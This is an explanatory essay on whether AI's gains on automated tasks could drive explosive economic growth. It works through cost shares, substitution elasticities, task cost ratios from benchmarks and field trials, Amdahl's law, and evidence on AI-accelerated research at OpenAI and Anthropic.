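# Whether AI's productivity gains on automated tasks are large enough for explosive economic growth

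## What has to be estimated, and how large a gain would be enough

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call economic growth explosive when world output grows by at least 30 percent in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries. Published answers to whether AI could cause such growth differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which converts published scenarios into yearly growth rates, includes a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade.

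Part of the disagreement is about how much work AI will be able to do, but the ability to do a person's work is not enough to make the economy grow. Suppose an insurer pays a person $50 to assess a claim, and an AI system can now assess the same claim equally well for $50. If the insurer switches, its costs and prices stay the same. The worker loses the job and is free to produce $50 worth of something else. But the chips, electricity and buildings used to run the AI could also have produced $50 worth of something else, which the economy now goes without, so total output barely changes.

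Jones and Tonetti prove a general version of this result. In their model, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. In the US sectors they studied, the productivity of machines on their tasks has grown faster than that of people by at least 3 percentage points a year. At a gap of 3 points, with wages and the price of capital unchanged, a machine that starts out costing the same as a person would take about 23 years to cost half as much as the person. The proof assumes smooth progress. If an AI system can do a task at a tenth of the human cost when it arrives, the switch also brings an immediate gain.

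The insurer's case also holds the economy's stock of machines fixed. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that automating a task moves its entire wage bill to the owners of capital, however small the saving. If investors respond by building more machines, including AI workers, output can rise even when the saving is almost zero.

### What counts as explosive

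Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when a year's inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130 percent of its maximum in all previous years. Using the previous maximum excludes recoveries. If the world lost half its output in a disaster and regained it the next year, output would grow by 100 percent, but the world would be no richer than before the disaster. They mean output as competent statistical agencies measure it, including new kinds of product. This measure leaves out much that people value. For example, a free AI assistant may benefit its users greatly but add little to measured output (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, 2025).

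For comparison, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Income doubles in 35 years at that rate, and in a little over two and a half years at 30 percent. Many of the models in this debate describe only the US economy, so comparing their results with the definition of explosive growth also requires assuming that the rest of the world adopts AI at a similar pace.

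### Cost share and task gain

Economists who study automation divide production into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or threshing grain. Every estimate of what AI adds to output depends on the cost share of the tasks AI takes over, the productivity gain on those tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

The cost share, written *s*, is the fraction of total cost spent on a given set of tasks. A widely used technology can still have a small cost share. Software, for example, accounts for about 2 percent of US output, and Jones calculates that an infinite supply of it would therefore make the country only about 2 percent richer.

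The task gain, λ, is the cost of having a person do a task divided by the cost of having AI do it equally well. In the insurer's case λ is 1. If the AI assessed claims for $25, λ would be 2. Speed and quality count as well, but the estimate has to include a price for them, such as the value to the customer of having a claim settled a week sooner or with fewer errors. The evidence is thinnest on the value of these advantages. AI systems could far surpass people in processing speed, access to information and ability to learn, but Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, describes the economic gains from such advantages as "currently unknown". The size of the task gain matters because it limits how much automation can raise output. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI never contributes more than nine times the human input on any task, even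 full automation raises output about tenfold at most.

For small gains, multiplying the share of tasks by the gain gives a fair first approximation. In the National Academies' example, an AI that makes half of the economy's tasks 20 percent more productive raises overall productivity by about 10 percent. A realistic share can be much smaller because it is the product of several fractions. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour receives 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of labour's tasks by 2030, and firms use it 40 percent of the time those tasks come up. The effective cost share is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 7 percent. Where firms use AI, it cuts the cost of the work by a factor of about 1.57, which raises total factor productivity by about 3 percent. Output rises by more, 8.3 percent, mainly because investors add capital.

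### Elasticity of substitution

In most production, tasks depend on one another, and simple multiplication does not account for this. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

A hypothetical publisher of translated manuals has two tasks, translating and checking, and each accounts for half of its costs. AI then multiplies the output of translations, while the number of checkers stays fixed. The table shows the publisher's total output, starting from 1.

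| Translations | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Infinitely many | 2 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is 0.5, the first tenfold improvement in translation brings nearly all the possible benefit. The next raises total output by less than a tenth, and even infinitely productive translation only doubles it, because every manual still needs checking, which becomes the bottleneck, or weak link. Jones and Tonetti build their model on this property. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. The National Academies describe the limiting case, in which a production process has 1,000 sequential steps and speeding up 999 of them does not increase throughput if the last one stays slow.

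If the publisher retrains all its translators as checkers, checking capacity doubles and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. There is still a ceiling, and its height depends heavily on σ. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes an illustrative calculation from an article by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19 percent. The publisher's example gives the same figure if σ is 0.2 and nobody changes jobs.

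The output multiplier, *G*, is output after automation divided by output before it, and one formula links it to *s*, λ and σ. Some authors describe substitution with ρ (or θ) instead of σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −1 is a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of −2 is a σ of one third. In Korinek and colleagues' work, however, ρ is the number of new tasks for people per automated task. They also state task gains as logarithms, so their 0.45 is a λ of 1.57.

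### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes scenarios of both kinds. In one, AI raises output by 7 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percent a year, and growth runs at 2.74 percent for the decade before falling back to 2.07 percent. In another, growth rises over about 20 years to 18 percent a year and stays there. That rate would transform the world economy but still fall short of explosive growth as Erdil and Besiroglu define it.

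When σ is below 1, automating a fixed set of tasks raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because output approaches a ceiling however good the machines become. For growth to stay higher, AI has to keep automating more tasks or speed up innovation. Jones argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, and that this requirement delays the large gains.

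A level effect can still produce explosive growth for a time. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth is that if automation multiplies output by a large enough factor in a short enough time, yearly growth will pass 30 percent during the rise, even if it later returns to its original rate. We therefore have to judge the size of the multiplier together with the time it takes to arrive.

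### The arrival-time test

Growth of 30 percent a year for *T* years multiplies output by 1.3 to the power *T*. A multiplier *G* can therefore yield 30 percent a year only if it arrives within

*T* = ln *G* / ln 1.3

years, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 1.3 is about 0.262.

For a multiplier of 1.18, the formula gives 0.63 years, which is less than the one year over which the definition measures growth, so such a gain cannot be explosive. Even if all of it arrived in one year, output would grow by 18 percent, or by about 20 percent with ordinary growth of 2 percent added. Jones's 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive labour is also too small, however fast adoption is.

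In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, when σ is 0.5, automating a third of all tasks can multiply output by at most 2.25, even if AI is infinitely productive on those tasks and all other inputs move to the remaining ones. For growth to be explosive, that gain would have to arrive within about 3 years, which is very little time for firms to reorganise a third of their work.

Their own example gives a far larger multiplier. They leave 10 percent of tasks to people, keep σ at 0.5, and find that output rises a hundredfold. Growth would still average 30 percent a year if that gain took about 17.5 years to arrive. But this result again assumes infinitely productive AI. With the nine-fold limit on task input, the multiplier would be at most 10, and the gain would have to arrive within about 9 years for growth to average 30 percent.

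| Output multiplier *G* | Longest arrival time for 30% a year | Average growth if spread over 10 years | Average growth if spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | under 8 months, so never | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 2.25 | about 3 years | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | about 9 years | 25.9% | 8.0% |
| 100 | about 17.5 years | 58.5% | 16.6% |

The test uses averages, but gains seldom arrive evenly. A multiplier that takes somewhat longer than the limit may still produce one explosive year in the middle of a slower rise. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI leaves output 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, which is about 7 percent a year when spread evenly over the four years from 2026. But almost all of the gain comes after 2027, and growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, which is still only half the rate that defines explosive growth.

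An estimate starts with λ on single tasks, including the value of any advantage in speed, knowledge or learning. The economist then weights each gain by the task's cost share and by how widely firms use AI for it, and uses a value for σ to account for the tasks that remain slow. The next step is to add the output of whatever machines and AI workers investors build in response. Finally, the economist works out how many years the resulting *G* takes to arrive and checks the answer against economic data.

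## Measuring AI's gain on a single task

An economist can estimate the task gain λ by comparing how much correct work a dollar buys from an AI system with how much it buys from a person. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes the comparison as

*c* = (*m* / *μ*) / (*H* / *w*)

where *m* is the machine's correct output per hour, *μ* is the hourly cost of running the machine, *H* is a person's correct output per hour and *w* is the hourly wage. (Benjamin Jones teaches at Northwestern University. The economist who calculated the value of an infinite supply of software is Charles Jones of Stanford.)

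Suppose a mathematician earns $60 an hour and solves six problems of a certain type in that time, so each correct solution costs $10. An AI system costs $5 an hour to run and produces two correct solutions in that time. It works at a third of the mathematician's speed, but its solutions cost $2.50 each, so the ratio of human to AI cost per solution is 4. At these prices, the AI would reach a ratio of 1, the point at which firms switch, if it produced one correct solution every two hours. Jones's *c* equals λ as long as a correct solution is worth the same to the buyer whoever produced it.

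Most benchmarks cover many tasks, so the ratios have to be averaged in some way. A plain average is enough if the aim is a high exam mark. But when designing a rocket, one bad component can ruin the rest, so Jones uses an average that gives more weight to the tasks where AI has the smallest advantage. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, his formula combines two equally important tasks with ratios of 1 and 100 into an overall ratio of about 3.3, compared with a plain average of 50.5.

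### Working out the ratio from a benchmark

Jones suggests applying his measure to *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research. The researchers gave agents 20 machine learning papers and asked them to rebuild the experiments without the original code. With help from the papers' authors, the researchers had divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, each marked pass or fail. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent on average.

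They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 percent on the same papers in a 36-hour run. AI companies have long since replaced both models, so these results now only illustrate the calculation.

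A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 at OpenAI's customer prices. To get a ratio, we also need a wage, and $100 an hour is a reasonable assumption for people with these skills. If the cost of o1 rises in proportion to its running time, the same experiment produces very different results.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Cost of AI | Cost of a person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: points scored per dollar in the longest runs | $1,200 for 26.6% | $4,800 for 41.4% | 2.6 |
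| o1's score, with a 12-hour run | $400 | $2,400 | 6 |
| o1's score, with a one-hour run | $33 | $2,400 | about 70 |
| The best human score | never reached | $4,800 | 0 |

The second and third rows are based on the fact that people needed about 24 hours to overtake o1, which earned most of its points in the first hour. o1 could have supplied a quick first draft of the code at a small fraction of the human price, but it could not have supplied the best replication available. The first row counts every point as equally valuable, although a quarter of a replication may be worth much less than a quarter of the value of a whole one. The human score is also the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs. Including the cost of the two weaker human attempts would raise the ratio in AI's favour.

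Benchmarks of paid work make the human cost easier to establish. In newer designs, professionals create the files for a realistic client project, write tasks based on them, and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. Agents then attempt the tasks with the same files and software. Suppose the professionals estimate that a task takes three hours, a person costs $100 an hour, and an agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time. A correct result then costs $300 from the person and, on average, $25 from the agent, a ratio of 12. This ratio assumes that the firm can identify successful attempts at no cost and can keep retrying after failures.

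### Time saved by workers who use AI

Most workplace trials of AI measure how much faster or better people work with its help. Readers can easily confuse this gain with the cost ratio for work that AI does alone.

For example, an analyst who earns $50 an hour takes an hour to write a report. With AI, half of the report is drafted for $1, and the analyst spends 10 minutes checking that half and 30 minutes writing the other. The analyst saves a third of the time and works 1.5 times as fast. The whole report costs $34.33 instead of $50, so the ratio of old cost to new is about 1.5. For the drafted half alone, the cost falls from $25 to $9.33, a ratio of 2.7. Leaving out the cost of checking would raise the ratio for that half to 25.

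The ratio of 1.5 applies to everything the firm spends on reports, and the ratio of 2.7 applies only to the half of that spending that AI took over. Used this way, both ratios give the same total gain. Applying 2.7 to the whole cost of reports would greatly overstate it.

Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review that he updated in March 2026, collects the main trials. Three studies that first appeared in 2023 shaped early estimates:

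- **Customer service.** Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large software firm as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour. The least experienced gained 30 to 35 percent and the most skilled gained almost nothing.
- **Writing.** Noy and Zhang gave 444 professionals short writing tasks and let a random group use ChatGPT. That group worked faster by 0.8 standard deviations, and evaluators who did not know who had used AI rated their work 0.4 standard deviations higher.
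- **Coding.** Peng and colleagues found that programmers with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished a single exercise, setting up a simple web server, 55.8 percent faster.

Later trials covered more realistic work. Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials of nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and estimated that an AI tool raised the number of completed code changes by 26 percent.

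METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in mature software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took two hours on average. The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent, but it slowed them down by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed it had sped them up by 20 percent. The sample was small and AI coding tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is now a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers. Its finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed is probably more lasting.

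Some of the strongest field evidence from 2026 comes from medicine. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group, or 44 percent fewer with AI. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 percent in both groups, and 82 cancers came to light between screenings in the AI group, compared with 93 in the standard group.

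Radiologists' productivity rose by a factor of 1.8 when measured by readings alone, and by a factor of 2.3 when measured by cancers found per reading. Neither figure includes the price of the software, which would lower the cost ratio, or the health benefit of finding a cancer early, which could raise the value of the work far more. The trial is unusually informative because it measured quality as well as effort, although it took place in one country with experienced radiologists.

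Many other trials measure quality in units with no obvious price. In 2026, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. These effects are large, but converting them into a task gain requires knowing what an employer would pay for an answer one standard deviation better.

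### Tasks that agents finish alone

People increasingly hand whole tasks to AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. The cost ratio is the natural measure for such work, and it depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds.

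OpenAI published success rates for its own researchers' agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

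What these rates are worth depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a person has to redo every task that the agent does not finish. If *p* is the success rate, *h* the human cost of the task, *a* the cost of the agent's attempt and *v* the cost of checking it, then

λ = *h* / (*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Even if the agent and the checking are free, λ cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). The table applies this limit to OpenAI's figures.

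| Type of research task | Finished without help | Highest λ if AI and checking are free | Highest λ if checking costs 10% of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | 46% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | 35% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Writing code to run models | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

These limits are low for such capable agents, but they rise steeply as failures become rare. Increasing the success rate from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit from 10 to 100, so a small improvement in reliability can matter more than a large cut in price.

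The calculation is also pessimistic because it treats an unfinished attempt as worthless, when an agent that gets stuck may need only a hint. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends ten minutes helping an agent finish a six-hour task still saves most of a working day. If a computer can detect failures, the agent can try again, and the limit no longer applies.

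### GitHub's rewrite as a cost ratio

Software rewrites come close to this last case, because programmers can test the new version against the old one. In 2026 GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, translated the program that runs its Copilot agent into the programming language Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that coding agents wrote most of the new version's more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, using roughly $120,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, while teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect it to other software. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that GitHub made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout.

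We also need the cost of doing the work without AI. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as writing that before agents the project would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". The quoted passage does not give the size of the team, so the table shows three possibilities, assuming that a developer costs $250,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, 14.5 weeks of Toub's time cost about $70,000.

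| Team without AI | Cost without AI | Ratio counting tokens only | Ratio counting tokens and Toub | Ratio counting tokens, Toub and three full-time teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people for 1 year | $1 million | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 people for 18 months | $3 million | 25 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 12 people for 2 years | $6 million | 50 | 32 | 15 |

Estimates of the gain range from 2.5 to 50. Assumptions about the hypothetical team alone change the estimate by a factor of six, and nobody can check them. Teammates' time could in principle be measured, and including it cuts the ratio by more than two thirds compared with counting only tokens. A ratio between 5 and 20 seems plausible, but this case doesn't justify a more precise estimate.

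Even a correct ratio would not measure how much GitHub saved. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". If so, GitHub would never have spent $3 million on it, and the company's gain is the value of the new software minus the cost of producing it. That value could be anywhere from slightly more than the cost of the AI project to the price of a human team. The new program runs 3 to 6 times faster in GitHub's standard tests, but a human team writing in Rust would probably have achieved a similar speedup.

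In many impressive examples of AI at work, valuing the new work at the old human price overstates AI's contribution to output. As AI gets cheaper, people use it for things that were not worth doing before, and these are worth less per unit than the work people already paid for.

### Errors that distort the estimate

**Choosing tasks that suit AI.** Imas describes a 2023 experiment that tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants using it worked 25 percent faster, and evaluators rated their results 40 percent higher. On a task chosen to be outside those abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI. Reporting only the first result would overstate AI's average benefit in consulting.

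Benchmarks have a similar bias toward programming. Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market in 2025. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 7.6 percent of employment but dominated the tests. Only 1.4 percent of benchmark coverage went to management and 0.3 percent to legal work. For the work that accounts for most wages in the economy, economists therefore have to guess λ from evidence about programming.

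Workers also choose which tasks to give AI. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent may reflect different assignments as well as better agents. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understates it if they now delegate harder tasks.

Published cases tend to leave out failures, because companies are more likely to publicise a successful project than an abandoned one. If, for every rewrite like GitHub's, two others cost as much and produced nothing usable, the ratio that counts tokens and the lead engineer in the middle row of the table above would fall from 16 to about 5. Nobody knows the failure rate for projects of this size, so a few celebrated cases are a poor basis for an economy-wide estimate.

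Measurements of AI's gain can be too high if they ignore the time people spend checking its work. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper. At $100 an hour, 20 hours of grading would cost $2,000, five times the cost of a 12-hour run of o1. If a human researcher's replication could be trusted without that check, adding the $2,000 to the AI's cost would cut the ratio in the second row of the PaperBench table from 6 down to 1.

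Checking can become cheaper too. PaperBench introduced an automated judge that cost about $66 per attempt and scored 0.83 out of 1 for accuracy when compared with expert grades. At GitHub, nobody read all the new code, and the team relied heavily on tests. Automated checking works best when a computer can recognise a correct result. In law or management, where mistakes may take years to appear, human checking is likely to take up much more of the saving.

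**Comparing work of unequal quality.** The developers in the trials by Cui and colleagues completed more code changes with AI, but the share of their software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books published tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. They estimate the eventual benefit to readers at 25 to 50 percent, mostly from the larger choice of books, so counting books would overstate the gain in productivity.

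Some losses of quality appear only later. In 2025 Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn a new programming library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for the others. A firm that measured only the time taken would not notice that its engineers understood less of their own code.

Measures of activity are even weaker evidence of output, because an agent's running time counts the same whether or not it produces anything useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher. But researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor work.

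**Trusting people's own estimates.** In the same report, the median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Taken literally, this means six people with agents produce as much as ten without, so agents multiply productivity by about 1.7. That estimate may be right, but METR's developers were also confident in theirs, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. The survey answers are even weaker evidence because the question was hypothetical.

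A cost ratio can mislead if it uses the wrong price for AI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, that used an estimated $165,000 worth of tokens. The programmer who did the rewrite works at Anthropic and did not have to pay for them. The cost ratio would be infinite if it were based on what he paid, even though the work used the same chips and electricity as it would have for a paying customer.

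Firms decide whether to use AI based on its price, but an estimate of what AI adds to the economy should use the cost of the resources it consumes, which AI companies rarely publish. OpenAI values its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, and The Rundown AI points out that such figures do not disclose what running the agents costs the company. Calculations based on list prices overstate λ if AI companies sell below cost to attract customers, and understate it if their prices include a large profit margin.

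The price of AI work also depends on how much of it people use. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth of agent work a day in October, about twice the September figure. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to heavier use and partly to a shift towards more expensive models. The price of a token may fall while the cost of a finished task stays the same or rises, because the newest agents use more tokens and attempt harder work. An estimate of λ should therefore use the total cost of each correct result, measured on the same tasks over time.

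## Estimating the value of working faster than people

AI often takes minutes to do work that takes a person hours. This speed can give a firm more output from each hour of machine time it pays for, and can let projects whose steps must be done in sequence finish earlier. The cost ratio already includes the extra output per hour, so an estimate should add a separate value only for finishing earlier.

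Suppose a lawyer who costs $100 an hour drafts a contract in five hours, and an AI system that costs $20 an hour drafts an equally good one in six minutes. The AI works 50 times as fast at a fifth of the hourly cost. Its draft costs $2 instead of $500, so λ is 250. Multiplying by 50 again would count the speed advantage twice and give 12,500.

Now suppose the AI company offers a version that works twice as fast for twice the hourly price. λ is still 250, and the client gains at most three minutes, which are worth nothing if the other side's lawyer takes two days to reply.

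### Amdahl's law

The steps that AI does not speed up limit how much sooner a project can finish. The usual formula for this limit is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the underlying argument about parallel computers in 1967:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and *k* is how many times faster they get. If a negotiation takes ten days, with eight spent on drafting and analysis and two on waiting for replies, *p* is 0.8. Doing the drafting and analysis ten times as fast shortens the negotiation to 2.8 days, a speed-up of 3.6, and doing them 100 times as fast shortens it to 2.08 days, a speed-up of 4.8. Even if they took no time, the negotiation would still take two days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

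| Share of time sped up (*p*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Going from 10 to 100 times human speed shortens the project by about a quarter when *p* is 0.8, and by more than four fifths when *p* is 0.99. The value of extreme speed therefore depends mostly on how much time the other steps take.

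Using a share of cost or of working hours for *p* is a mistake. A drug company may spend little on staff during the year it waits for patients' results, but the whole year counts towards the finishing date. Only the longest chain of dependent steps determines that date. If a firm trains its staff while builders finish the office, and the building work takes longer, training them faster does not let the firm open sooner.

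### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks such a system would speed up science greatly, but not instantly. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output, and Amodei proposes asking the same about extra intelligence, which he calls measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence". Just as an air force without planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist.

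Amodei lists several things that would still take time or stay out of reach:

- **The physical world.** Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human trials often take years. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Unpredictability.** Even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today.
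- **People and laws.** Trials have legal requirements, and the public and governments change their habits slowly.
- **Physical limits.** Computation, for example, needs a minimum amount of energy.

A hypothetical drug takes ten years to develop, with four years spent on thinking, analysis and paperwork and six on experiments and trials. If AI did the first part 100 times as fast, the total would fall to just over six years, making development about 1.7 times as fast. Even faster AI would save at most a couple more weeks.

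Yet Amodei believes the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more. Even if AI thinks 100 times as fast as people, a single project could go ten times as fast only if thinking took up at least 91 percent of its time, which is implausible for most laboratory work. His argument depends on choosing better projects and pursuing many of them at once. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He notes that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing.

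This is reasonable evidence that talent is scarce in biology. But his examples are all successes and leave out equally talented people whose ideas failed in the laboratory. His argument that the limits themselves can loosen is stronger. If AI helps develop a reliable cell test that replaces an animal test, the slow part of the project shrinks too, and a calculation that holds *p* fixed will understate the long-run gain.

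Benjamin Jones gives Amodei's phrase a precise meaning with a model of research in which a small improvement in machines raises the rate of progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 20 percent of its budget on machines, making them 10 percent more productive speeds up its progress by about 2 percent. This return falls as the machines improve, because a growing share of the budget goes to the people doing everything else. It rises again if AI takes over more of the tasks.

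*AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people knew of before. Jones notes that a promising suggestion is often only the beginning of a research project. Someone still has to find out whether each material is useful.

### Many copies and one fast worker

A million copies working at ten times human speed do as much thinking in an hour as ten million people. But the ten million people may achieve less, because adding workers is a poor substitute for speed when steps depend on one another.

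Suppose a proof has twelve steps, each of which takes a person a month and builds on the one before. An AI working at ten times human speed finishes in about five weeks. Ten AIs working at human speed still need a year, unless they can divide up a single step. If the job were 120 separate literature reviews, the ten AIs would finish at the same time as the fast one.

Parallel workers also duplicate each other's efforts. If ten researchers each pick one of 20 promising ideas at random, they will test about eight different ideas on average, while one researcher working ten times as fast would test ten. Copies of an AI could avoid much of this waste by sharing a list of what they have tried, but identical copies may tend to think of the same ideas.

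Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also distinguishes faster researchers from more researchers. She describes a tenfold gain in research labour as each researcher living in a "time warp bubble" and experiencing ten days for every day outside. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would achieve less. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research as much.

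Numerical estimates of the loss in research are mostly based on a shortage of computing power for experiments, not duplicated effort. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, ten times the labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times the labour makes it about 13 times as fast. Cotra assumes an exponent of 0.5 for labour, so the same increases make progress 3.2 and 10 times as fast. Duplicated effort would reduce these gains further.

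### AI research at Anthropic

AI development is a good test of these ideas because researchers use AI heavily and their experiments run on computers, which makes them much quicker than experiments with cell cultures or clinical trials. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

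METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

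According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The faster pace may also apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. But Anthropic's own figures are consistent with the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly put AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

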